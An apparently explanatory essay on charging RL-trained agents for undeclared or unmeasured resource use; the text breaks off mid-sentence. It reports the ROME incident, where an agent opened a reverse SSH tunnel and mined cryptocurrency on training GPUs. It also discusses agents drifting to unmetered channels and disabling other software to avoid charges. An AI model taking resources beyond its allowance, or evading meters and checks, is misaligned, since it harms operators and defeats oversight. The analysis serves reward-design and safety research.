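# Default-deny pricing of undeclared resource use in agent training

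## Why agents are charged for resources, and what the charge misses

Default-deny pricing is a proposed rule for training AI agents by reinforcement learning. Before a task starts, the agent declares how much of each resource it will use, such as the number of search-engine calls or minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). Afterwards, the training system charges the agent heavily for any use it did not declare and any use nobody can explain, without first checking whether that use did harm. In a stricter version, work that drew on undeclared resources earns no reward. The rule is meant to cover resources that ordinary practice misses, because designers usually charge an agent only for those they thought to measure. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent under the whole rule, so the case for and against it rests on experiments with its parts and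 on analogies from neighbouring fields.

### Agents, reward and the price of a call

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text) connected to software that carries out what the model writes. The model writes a line of code or a request to a web service, and the software runs it and returns the result as text, which the model reads before its next step. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) formalizes this by treating actions and observations as strings, assigning a cost to exploring, and giving the reward when the agent commits to an answer.

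*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes reinforcement learning as a loop of three stages. In the rollout stage, the agent works on a task for many turns, producing a record of actions and observations called a trajectory. In the reward stage, a program gives the trajectory a single score, for instance 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions from high-scoring trajectories more likely. A resource can influence this process only by changing the score.

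If the reward depends only on success, an agent is not penalized for waste. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 trajectories from two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools. They found that 82.8% of the trajectories had at least one tool call that the agent could have dropped or merged with its neighbour, and they judged 68% of all calls removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The larger model did little better than the smaller one (80.2% of its trajectories had such a call, against 85.7%), which suggests that the waste comes more from the training objective than from a lack of skill. The waste also compounds, because the result of each call stays in the text that the model processes again on every later turn.

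The usual remedy is a cost term. In its simplest form

reward = task score − price × use.

*RetroAgent* (2026), for example, trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to available building blocks. A complete route scores 1.0, minus 0.02 for every call to a chemistry model beyond the twentieth, up to a maximum deduction of 0.3. A similar deduction applies to routes with too many steps. An agent that finds a short route in 30 calls therefore scores 0.8, while one that finds the same route in 20 scores 1.0. Over many rollouts, training shifts the model towards making fewer calls.

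A badly designed charge can make giving up score higher than succeeding. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and each call is charged a flat 0.02 with no maximum, a success that took 60 calls scores −0.2, and the agent would do better by giving up at once. *RetroAgent* avoids this by capping the charge and scoring failure at −1.0 (−1.5 if the agent never makes a valid tool call). *xRouter* (2025), which trains a model to route queries to cheaper or more expensive models, uses multiplication instead of subtracting a charge from the success score. Its reward is R × (K − λC), where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, K is a fixed bonus, C is the spending on model calls and λ sets how heavily that spending counts. A failure therefore scores 0 regardless of spending.

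Charging for tool calls can teach an agent to stop making them. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter baseline with a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted towards making no tool calls. Their own design also charges for evidence the agent never gathered, and it adds a known successful trajectory to each group of compared rollouts. With those changes, the call count stayed well above zero at all three model sizes they trained. On GAIA, five of the six resulting settings made fewer calls than the untrained model and solved more tasks. At least on that benchmark, then, a well-designed charge on a metered resource can reduce waste without making the agent less capable.

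### What a cost term leaves free

Each of these formulas penalizes a short list of things. *xRouter* penalizes only model calls. *RetroAgent* penalizes model calls and route depth, and adds small penalties for malformed actions. *CARE-PO* penalizes tool calls and counts a repeated call twice, but its penalty is the same whether a call runs Python for one second or several minutes. A short list is enough for the three designs' purpose, which was to save money or time on known expenses, but the reward doesn't account for anything that isn't listed.

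A *metered channel* is a resource whose use someone records and attributes to the agent, such as tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), tool calls or GPU time. An *unmeasured channel* is a way of obtaining resources without the use being recorded and attributed to the agent, such as a shared server with one bill for the whole department or a working password left in a configuration file. The *declared budget*, d, is the amount of each resource that the agent says, before starting work, it will use. *Undeclared use* is any use beyond d, including use of a resource the agent did not declare. Declaring is separate from metering, so an agent that declares 20 GPU minutes and uses 40 has made undeclared use of a metered channel. An agent may also honestly declare an hour on the shared server, although no meter can confirm the figure.

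Suppose an agent must process a data set and can do it in two ways. Both need 10 tool calls. One also takes 20 minutes on a metered GPU, and the other takes 60 minutes on a slower shared server, where no meter attributes usage to the agent. Success scores 1. The designer charges 0.02 per tool call and 0.01 per GPU minute. A server minute also costs the organisation 0.01, but the formula doesn't include it.

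| | GPU route | Shared-server route |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 |
| GPU minutes | 20 | 0 |
| Server minutes | 0 | 60 |
| Reward with no cost term | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward with calls and GPU time priced | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward with all three priced | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With no cost term the two routes score the same, and training has no reason to favour either. Pricing two resources out of three creates a preference that was not there before, and it favours the route that costs the organisation more. Raising the price makes matters worse: at 0.02 per GPU minute the GPU route falls to 0.4, and the advantage of the shared server doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. (There is also a general theorem about objectives that omit some of what people care about, of which more belongs with the theory of penalties.)

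In the example, the agent does not need to know that a meter exists or intend to avoid the charge. Training will reinforce use of the server if some rollouts happen to use it and score higher. If no rollout uses the server, training has nothing to reinforce and the incentive has no effect. How often agents find such channels is therefore an empirical question that cannot be settled by arithmetic.

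### Two presumptions about what nobody listed

A system is *default-allow* if whatever its rules do not mention is permitted, or free. All the cost terms above are default-allow, and so are the spending limits in a current commercial product. Docker's documentation page *Budget* describes three optional limits, on money, tokens and working time, for agents that run under Docker's software. By default an agent has no budget, and if the user declares one, any limit left unset is unlimited.

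These ceilings stop a run and do not enter a training reward, but they show how some resource use can go uncounted in a metered system. The money ceiling counts only responses that the software can price, so using a model with no price on file, such as a privately hosted one, adds nothing to the total. Docker warns the user and marks the reading as incomplete, and the user can supply a price by hand. Until then, an agent whose only ceiling is 50 cents can use the unpriced model indefinitely. The software is stricter about missing budgets: if a user's configuration refers to a budget name that does not exist, it reports an error and does not let the agent run uncapped.

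Under *default-deny*, whatever the rules do not mention is forbidden or expensive. Applied throughout, it would treat an unset limit as a limit of zero and bill a model without a price at a punitive rate until someone supplied the real one. The idea has long been known in computer security as fail-safe defaults. E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that a system should refuse access unless someone has identified a condition for granting it.

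One argument for denying access by default is that the designers of any large system will forget some objects or think poorly about them, and a forgotten object is safer if no one can access it. The other is that mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon notices, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions lets in someone who should have been refused, and in normal use nobody may ever find out.

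Both arguments carry over to pricing up to a point. Under a default-allow cost term, a designer who forgets the shared server gets good scores and a healthy training curve, and learns of the omission from the department's bill, if at all. Default-deny pricing applies a high default charge to any undeclared use, including use of the forgotten server. If the system detects that use, runs on the server score badly, which gives the designer a reason to investigate.

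The analogy weakens at the words "if the system notices". An access check runs before a resource is used, whereas a price applies afterwards, and only to use that leaves some trace. Where there is no meter, the training system has to take a coarse total, such as the electricity reading for a whole machine, and subtract everything that the logs can attribute. It also charges for the remainder, called the *residual*, no matter who caused it.

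Mistakes under default-deny are also less certain to be noticed in training. When a system wrongly locks a person out, they complain to somebody. A wrong charge just shifts the model's weights slightly away from what it was doing, which may have been the right way to do the job. Unless someone audits the charges, overly strict pricing can go unnoticed as easily as overly lax pricing, and its only visible effect is an agent that does less.

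### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow*, a paper by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, which has ties to Alibaba, describes the case people cite most readily of an agent taking resources nobody offered it. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred irregularly over several runs, so the team matched the firewall's timestamps against its records of the agent's activity. The odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it.

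The team singles out two acts. The agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. This is an encrypted connection that starts from the inside, so a firewall that only screens incoming traffic does not stop it, and someone outside can use it to reach in. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had provisioned for its work, which took computing power away from training and raised the bill. The prompts had not asked for either act, and the team writes that the tasks did not require them.

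For resource pricing, how the agent's acts were discovered matters as much as the acts themselves. The team reports that the first signal came from security equipment, not from the training curves. The reward stage's output did not draw anyone's attention to the GPUs. After the firewall raised the alarm, someone still had to work out that the agent was the cause, and any charge for undeclared use would depend on that attribution.

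The report does not show that the mining or the tunnel earned reward. Its account of the incident gives no scores for the episodes concerned and does not compare them with episodes free of such acts. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", which is an interpretation. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* went further and suggested that the search for rewards had led the agent to cross its boundaries, but the incident account offers no data for that claim. The acts may instead have been rewarded by accident, since a single score for a whole trajectory gives some credit even to pointless acts if the run succeeds, but nobody has shown that this happened either.

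It is also unclear which model was responsible. In a LessWrong discussion thread, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, one commenter noted that the incident appears in the part of the report about preparing data, before the part about training. The agent may therefore have been one of the models that produced example trajectories for ROME, rather than ROME itself under reinforcement learning. Another comment quotes a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that the model was investigating abnormal processor use on a server for a security audit and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner as part of a suspicious scenario. The statement is second-hand, and neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately answered Axios' questions when it covered the story in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. If the statement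 is genuine, the mining was a clumsy attempt at the assigned job and has little to do with agents drifting towards free resources.

On either reading, the incident is good evidence that an agent can draw on resources outside its task while the people training it monitor other things, but poor evidence that it did so because those resources carried no charge. The incentive in the shared-server example needs support from experiments that record the reward. The effects of default-deny pricing also need testing. A heavy charge on undeclared use might remove the incentive to use unmeasured channels, or it might only lead training to favour channels that even the coarse total misses. It is also unclear how much useful work the charge suppresses, since an agent that needed a tool nobody had foreseen will score as badly as one that had no good reason to use it.

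## How the default charge is calculated

No published paper appears to state default-deny pricing as a single formula. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that exist separately: prices per unit of use, penalties for exceeding a budget, and methods for comparing a total reading with declared activity. For one run it comes to

reward = S − Σ c·d − Σ P·max(0, u − d) − Σ k·max(0, e)

S is the task score, and Σ sums over resources. For each resource, d is the declared budget, c is the ordinary price per unit, u is the use that a meter attributes to the agent, and P is the higher price for each unit beyond d. A resource the agent never declared has d = 0, so every recorded unit of it is charged at P. The last term charges the residual, e, at price k. P and k together make up the default charge.

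### A worked run

An agent declares ten searches and 30 GPU minutes, completes its task and scores 1. It used twelve searches and 25 GPU minutes. A meter on the machine's network connection recorded 50 MB of outbound data, of which logged activity accounts for 42 MB.

| Item | Calculation | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Declared searches | 10 × 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Searches beyond the declaration | 2 × 0.05 | 0.10 |
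| Declared GPU minutes | 30 × 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Unexplained outbound data | 8 MB × 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 0.34 |

The reward is therefore 0.66. The charge covers all 30 declared GPU minutes, including the five the agent didn't use. If it covered only actual use, an agent could declare a thousand minutes at no extra charge, and P would never apply. The two undeclared searches add 0.10 to the charge, the same as the ten declared ones. If the agent had declared all twelve, the total charge for searches would have been 0.12 instead of 0.20.

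The evidence for the last charge is weaker. The search log shows that the agent made the extra searches, but the agent is only presumed to be responsible for the 8 MB. A background software update may have sent the data, or the agent may have copied a file to an outside server, but the charge is 0.08 in either case.

### What the residual depends on

A residual can be calculated only for a channel that a coarse meter covers. The network meter in the example does not measure processor time on a shared server, so e would stay at zero if an agent moved its work there. The department's single bill for the server is not enough to calculate a residual for one run.

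The meter and the logs also have to use the same unit. Both count outbound data in megabytes, but for computation the coarse meter usually measures electricity while the logs record jobs, so someone has to convert one into the other. Researchers who study how countries might verify AI treaties have run into this problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define compute accounting as measuring how much AI computation an operator performs and checking that declared uses account for a high share of it, ideally all. An honest operator can fail this check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who reports a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. A third of the actual computation would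 then count as residual.

A better meter does not solve the conversion problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) assumes that the power meter has no error and that the declared work really ran. Even so, the inspector cannot observe how much power each operation takes, how much the idle machine draws, or how the operations divide between declared and hidden work, and the operator controls all of these. An agent in training has less control over its machine, but if it writes its own code, it can still choose the number format, which the paper assumes the operator can do. One alternative that Baker and colleagues list is to check whether each workload's physical signature matches something declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that an NVIDIA H200 GPU draws.

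### Measurement error and tolerance bands

The residual e also includes the coarse meter's error. Suppose the error on outbound data is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MB. In an honest run whose logs explain everything, e is then positive half the time and negative half the time. The default charge applies only to positive residuals, so the errors do not cancel. On average, such a run is charged for 5/√(2π), or about 2 MB, which lowers its reward by 0.02.

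One remedy is a tolerance band within which the residual is free. With a band of 10 MB, or two standard deviations, the agent in the worked run would not have been charged 0.08. The table compares three rules by their *false-charge rate*, f (the share of honest runs wrongly charged for undeclared use), and their *detection rate*, q (the share of runs with undeclared use that are charged for it). The dishonest run in the comparison sends 10 MB that is not accounted for in any log.

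| Rule | f | Average charge, honest run | q | Average charge, 10 MB undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 50% | 2.0 MB | 98% | 10.0 MB |
| 10 MB band, charge on the excess | 2% | 0.04 MB | 50% | 2.0 MB |
| 10 MB band, charge on everything once outside it | 2% | 0.3 MB | 50% | 7.0 MB |

Charging only for the excess outside the band removes nearly all of the false charge, but it also creates a free allowance about as wide as the band. With the band, an agent that sends 10 MB without declaring it is charged, on average, the same as an honest agent would be without the band. The band weakens the deterrent against small, steady leaks even more. Sending an extra 2 MB in every run raises the average charge by 1.2 MB without a band and by less than 0.1 MB with one. Charging for the whole residual once it leaves the band recovers much of the deterrent against large amounts, but makes the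 charge jump at the band's edge. An honest run with an error of 9.9 MB is charged nothing, while one with an error of 10.1 MB is charged for all of it.

A designer could also drop the band and let negative residuals earn a credit. Errors would then cancel over many runs, and the average charge for honest runs would be zero. But the reward would be noisier, and the agent would earn a bonus for anything that makes its logged use higher than its actual use.

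### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear safeguards have a long-established procedure for acting on a remainder of this kind. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* defines the quantity in its title, usually shortened to MUF, as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If the stocktake finds 108.5 kg, MUF is 1.5 kg.

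The Department distinguishes countable items from bulk material. For items, MUF should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that MUF for bulk material is never exactly zero, even in normal operation, because every measurement has some error. The same distinction applies to resource use. A tool call that appears in the total but not in the agent's log is a real discrepancy, so tool calls need no tolerance band. Resources measured in megabytes or kilowatt-hours do need one, to allow for measurement error.

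Sandia calculates the uncertainty of MUF from the errors in every input, output and inventory measurement, and notes that regulators often limit it because no statistical test can make up for poor measurement. In its error model each error is a percentage of the amount measured, so the uncertainty grows with the plant's throughput. A resource meter with proportional errors would penalize heavy but honest use. If the error is 10%, or 5 MB on a reading of 50 MB, an honest run that sends 500 MB has an error of 50 MB and is charged, on average, for about 20 MB, or 0.20 of its reward. Widening the band in proportion would spare that run, but would also give the largest users the largest free allowance. Nuclear plants pose the same difficulty, because the amount that inspectors want to detect stays fixed as the plant grows. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against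 Diversion* revisits Miller's earlier argument that the international detection goals for such amounts are a reasonable standard for judging whether safeguards work.

According to Sandia, Avenhaus and Jaech proved that, at a fixed false-alarm rate, a single balance over the whole period is more likely to detect a slow loss than any combination of balances over parts of it. Drawing up accounts more often, or for smaller areas, does help to locate a loss. In the network example, an extra 2 MB in one run is hidden by an error of 5 MB. Over 100 runs it adds up to 200 MB, against a combined random error of 50 MB, and is easy to detect. A meter that always reads 2 MB too high would produce the same 200 MB, so the total alone does not prove that the agent used the extra data. Training, however, needs a separate reward for each run, and the pooled figure cannot show which runs deserve the charge.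 Default-deny pricing therefore has to work on single runs, where slow leaks are hardest to detect.

The nuclear precedent also differs from the default charge in that an unexplained kilogram leads to an investigation, whereas an unexplained megabyte leads straight to a penalty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the accounts that states submit. Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large diversions, and apply more sensitive methods to a random sample to find small ones. The agency accepts a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material. Markin writes that accounting deters theft through the threat of detection, in *Basic Concepts of Materials Accounting*, a text for a course at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nuclear practice thus supports acting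 on a residual without proof of wrongdoing, but it does not support skipping the inquiry. A training team could add an inquiry by using large residuals to choose which runs' logs to read closely.

### Setting the price of undeclared use

The simplest choice is a fixed multiple of the ordinary price. In the worked run, P is five times c. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) report the closest published tests in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models of two sizes on a simple gridworld and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out errands in simulated apps. The prompt gave the agent a budget of turns, tool calls or tokens, and the agent saw the remaining balance after every turn. Unlike in default-deny pricing, the agent did not choose the budget, each model handled only one resource, and a meter recorded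 all the use that counted. The results therefore bear on P but not on the residual.

One of the ten budget-based rewards they compared has a fixed price. It deducts half of the proportional overspend, up to a maximum of 0.5. With a budget of ten searches, each extra search lowers the reward by 0.05, as in the worked run, but with a budget of 100 the deduction is only 0.005. This reward came last. On average, the share of tasks its agents solved within budget was 14.0 percentage points below the best result at each budget. A likely reason is that the deduction is too mild, since a success at twice the budget still scores 0.5, compared with 0 for a failure within budget.

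A fixed penalty failed more plainly in a medical simulation. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an agent that controls blood sugar within a hard limit on interventions. When the researchers replaced the limit with a penalty, the agent made 82.6 interventions per episode, 106.5% over budget, for a 6.2% relative improvement in control. The penalty was small next to the reward for controlling blood sugar. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, though, because the agent could also no longer observe its budget.

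**Severity levels.** P can also depend on the kind of act, as it does in the reinforcement learning component of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for enforcing rules on agents. Microsoft's *RL Training Governance with Violation Penalties* explains that if breaking a rule helps an agent complete more tasks, training will reward the breach. In the GovernedEnvironment design, each action therefore passes through a policy engine, and each violation lowers the reward. The draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent Lightning Fast-Path* (2025), sets a base penalty of 10 and multiplies it by 10 for a critical violation, by 5 for a high one and by 1 for a medium or low one. A critical violation also ends the episode. Every step lowers the reward by 0.1, and a successful step without violations adds a bonus of 10. If success itself scores 1, a successful step totals 10.9 without violations,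 −9.1 with a medium violation and −99.1 with a critical one.

A companion function, PolicyReward, scores whole runs, with penalties of 100, 50, 10 and 1 for the four levels, a bonus of 5 for a run without violations, and a floor of −100. Together, these values may have effects a designer did not intend. A clean failure scores 5 and a success with one low-level violation scores 0, so an agent scores higher by giving up than by succeeding with a minor violation. A success with one critical violation scores −99, and a second critical violation lowers the score by only one more point. Microsoft's *RL Training Governance*, a tutorial, recommends harsher penalties early in training and milder ones once violations are rare. Its harsh settings raise the penalty to 200 for a critical violation and 100 for a high one but leave the floor at −100, so a successful run with one critical violation scores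 −100, only one point below a successful run with one high violation. Any default charge with a floor or a cap has this weakness, because an agent that has reached the limit can use more undeclared resources without further penalty.

Microsoft's design has large penalties but is default-allow. The tutorial's example lists database commands to refuse and sets a spending ceiling, and an act that breaks no rule incurs no penalty. The design is also default-allow when one kind of check fails. If the environment has to poll the policy engine for violations and the poll fails, the specification has the environment count zero violations for that step and continue, so the step can still receive the clean bonus. Default-deny pricing would treat the missing reading as unexplained use. Microsoft (2026), announcing the toolkit, claimed that the component "ensures zero policy violations during reinforcement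 learning training", but the specification contains no training results to support this. The policy engine can block an action before it runs, but the specification also allows some violations to proceed with only a warning.

**A price that training adjusts.** In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit, and a multiplier (the price of breaking it) rises or falls until the agent complies. Lamb and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, called Rate, in which a run over budget pays a flat amount no matter how large the excess. Each budget has its own price, which starts at zero and changes after every batch that includes the budget:

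change in price = step size × (share of runs over budget − 0.05)

The 0.05 is the share of runs allowed to go over budget. For the larger model the step size was 0.06, so the price rises by 0.024 if 45% of the runs go over budget and falls by 0.003 if none do. The price is capped at 1 so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. However, the agent may keep going over budget after the price reaches the cap, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

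Rate's average shortfall was 7.5 points, about half that of the fixed price. Its weakness is that the flat charge has no effect when every run goes over budget. The training algorithm compares eight runs at the same task and budget and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so deducting the same amount from all eight doesn't change the comparison. (A constant meter error that lowers every run's reward equally would cancel out too.) A charge per unit still favours the run with the smallest excess. A reward called Dual, which combines the flat learned price with the graded deduction, had the smallest shortfall, 2.9 points. This supports charging P by the unit, but it isn't strong evidence for learning P, since a fixed rule that gives no reward to runs over budget came within half a point of Dual. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per method, too few to separate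 results that close.

Other work uses the same feedback. *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026) raises the price of computation when a batch exceeds its budget and lowers it otherwise, adjusting the price more slowly than the agent's policy changes. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) applies a multiplier to the number of clarifying questions a coding model asks. With budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 questions per task, the multiplier rose early and settled at a positive value. With budgets above one question, it stayed at zero because the model never reached the limit. With a budget of zero, the model did not stop asking questions within the 80 rounds of training.

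A multiplier that starts at zero is a poor fit for default-deny pricing, because undeclared use is not charged until it occurs in enough runs. With a tolerated share of 5%, an agent that used a forgotten server in one run out of fifty would never raise the price. A designer could instead start the price P at its ceiling and let it fall. With Lamb and colleagues' step size, 120 updates without a violation would lower the price from 1 to 0.64.

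The multiplier would also respond to the meter's error if it were applied to the residual. If any residual above zero counts as a violation, half of honest runs are violations, and the price reaches its ceiling in about 37 updates whatever the agent does. With the 10 MB band, only about 2% of honest runs count as violations, so the price stays at zero for an honest agent. It also stays at zero for an agent that exceeds the band in a further 2% of its runs.

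## Penalties on effects the designer did not list

The case for charging by default rests largely on a theoretical result about incomplete objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but rewards only some of them. The paper proves that an agent optimizing such a reward for long enough will sacrifice the other attributes, and it gives conditions under which the loss outweighs the gain. One proposed remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. A default charge is a softer version of that remedy, and similar methods appear in research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent causes while doing its task.

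### When the objective leaves something out

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. The designer's utility, U, rises with every attribute, so for a training cluster the attributes might be finished tasks, spare GPU minutes and spare minutes on a shared server. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world is at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. It changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint permits.

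By Theorem 1, if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process has settled while some server minutes are still spare. Using up a few of them relaxes the constraint and leaves room to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The resulting state is possible and has a higher proxy utility, so the process cannot have settled at the best state for the proxy.

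Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, assuming the system starts with high diversity and well-being and no attribute can fall below zero.

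| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. The last step raises the proxy by 0.1 but lowers total utility by almost 2. Someone who watched only the proxy would see only improvement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots, total utility ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers reward.

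Theorem 1 does not by itself imply harm, since other gains may outweigh the loss from driving an attribute to its floor. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unbounded harm, which means that for any level of utility u, the agent will end up at or below u if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Every incomplete proxy leads to unbounded harm exactly when, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because trades that raise utility at first eventually lower it.

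The harm from using up a resource depends heavily on how low that resource can fall. Spare time on a shared server cannot fall below zero, so an agent that exhausts it can deprive the department of no more than the server's whole capacity. The damage from a leaked password has no such obvious limit. In the model, sacrificing any attribute also always frees something that can be used to raise the proxy, whereas a spare server minute is worthless to an agent whose task cannot run there. Training reinforces only behavior that appears in rollouts, which may fall well short of complete optimization. The theorems therefore describe the direction in which strong optimization pushes, but do not predict the result of a particular training run.

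Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. A designer can usually patch a reward after seeing it fail, but the paper's theorem concerns a reward that stays fixed. It sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain to be safe when a very capable agent optimizes it. The minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about, because the designer then has to specify many safe alternatives. Marklund et al. suggest that the designer of a coding agent might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to describe.

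That result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another or, in an extension, nothing about outcomes in a different cluster. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who objects to an agent taking one GPU without permission will probably object to it taking another. The argument is still a reason to prefer a default to a list, because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. But "charge for whatever the agent did not declare" is itself a short, fixed rule, and under the same assumptions it contains far too little information to make a sufficiently capable agent safe.

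### Holding the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to leave the proxy incomplete but forbid the agent to change any attribute the proxy omits. The designer defines the proxy as the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, so the two are equal as long as those attributes do not change.

In the recommender example, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 takes up 98 of the 100 units of attention. The remaining 2 units are already split as well as possible between revenue and engagement, so the agent can't improve anything and total utility stays at 16. The freeze prevents the fall to 14.1, but also the rise to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their guarantee covers the direction of change but not its size.

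The designer can reach the best state by combining freezing with regular revision. At each step, the designer picks the attribute that would add the most utility per unit of constraint and the one that would add the least, lets the agent trade between those two, and freezes the others. If the agent first trades diversity for revenue, both settle at 5 and the total rises to 18. Trading well-being for engagement then raises it to 20. A training team could similarly review the default charges that agents incur and give an ordinary price to any resource that turns out to be worth using.

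To keep an attribute fixed, the training system must be able to detect when it changes. The designer does not need to know what a server minute is worth, but the system must detect when the agent uses one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the modification as allowing reward functions "that reference the full state", and concede that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

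The same requirement applies to a default charge, which replaces the prohibition with a high price. Suppose a designer has priced J resources and meters cover M of the L attributes that matter, with M larger than J. Default pricing extends the reward from J attributes to M. If M is smaller than L, the reward is still incomplete, and Theorem 1 applies to the unmetered attributes. A default charge can therefore make up for a missing price only where a meter exists. A coarse meter helps because one reading can cover many uses that nobody thought of, though only as part of the residual.

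### Whitelisting

In *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post written under the name TurnTrout, the researcher Alex Turner proposes to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns each object probabilities of being, for example, a chair, an intact vase or a broken vase. When these probabilities change, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability moved, unless that kind of change is on a whitelist. If the probability that an object is an intact vase drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability that it is a broken vase rises by as much, the penalty is proportional to 0.8. The designer can build the whitelist from recordings of acceptable behaviour. Each entry covers a change in one direction only, so allowing the agent to mend a vase does not allow it to break one.

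TurnTrout compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting agent in 100 small, randomly generated gridworlds, where both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking any. With more noise it failed up to 10 of the 100 levels, presumably because false readings added penalties to harmless moves. The test favoured the method in one respect, because everything that could go wrong was a change to an object the agent already had a category for.

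An unlisted effect here is any kind of change that is not on the whitelist. The equivalent for resources is using one that the agent did not declare. TurnTrout also suggests a version with quotas, which penalizes a change only after it has happened more often than it would have without the agent. Replacing that quota with the declared budget d gives the charge on use beyond d. A designer approves the whitelist, whereas the agent writes its own declaration.

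TurnTrout argues that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour, which is also the argument for fail-safe defaults. This holds only for effects the agent's categories can register. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves an object that still looks like a hard drive, so the agent incurs no penalty. Similarly, copying a password out of a configuration file uses almost no data or processor time, so resource pricing barely penalises it, yet it can open a channel to another machine. Slow changes can also escape the whitelist penalty because it discounts small shifts as noise, and a tolerance band on resource use can miss slow leaks for the same reason.

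A more awkward problem is what TurnTrout calls clinginess. The agent is penalized for unlisted effects no matter who causes them, so it has a reason to stop other people from causing them. In the LessWrong comment thread *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, one reader calls this the most damning flaw, arguing that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved agent behave badly.

A charge on the residual creates the same incentive. If a background update sent the unexplained 8 MB in the earlier worked run, an agent that disabled the updater before starting work would score 0.08 higher. Training would then reinforce tampering with other software, although the charge was meant to prevent unauthorized activity. Another reader in the thread suggests penalizing only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. That requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what would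 have happened in that case.

### Reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do without a list. At each step their agent receives

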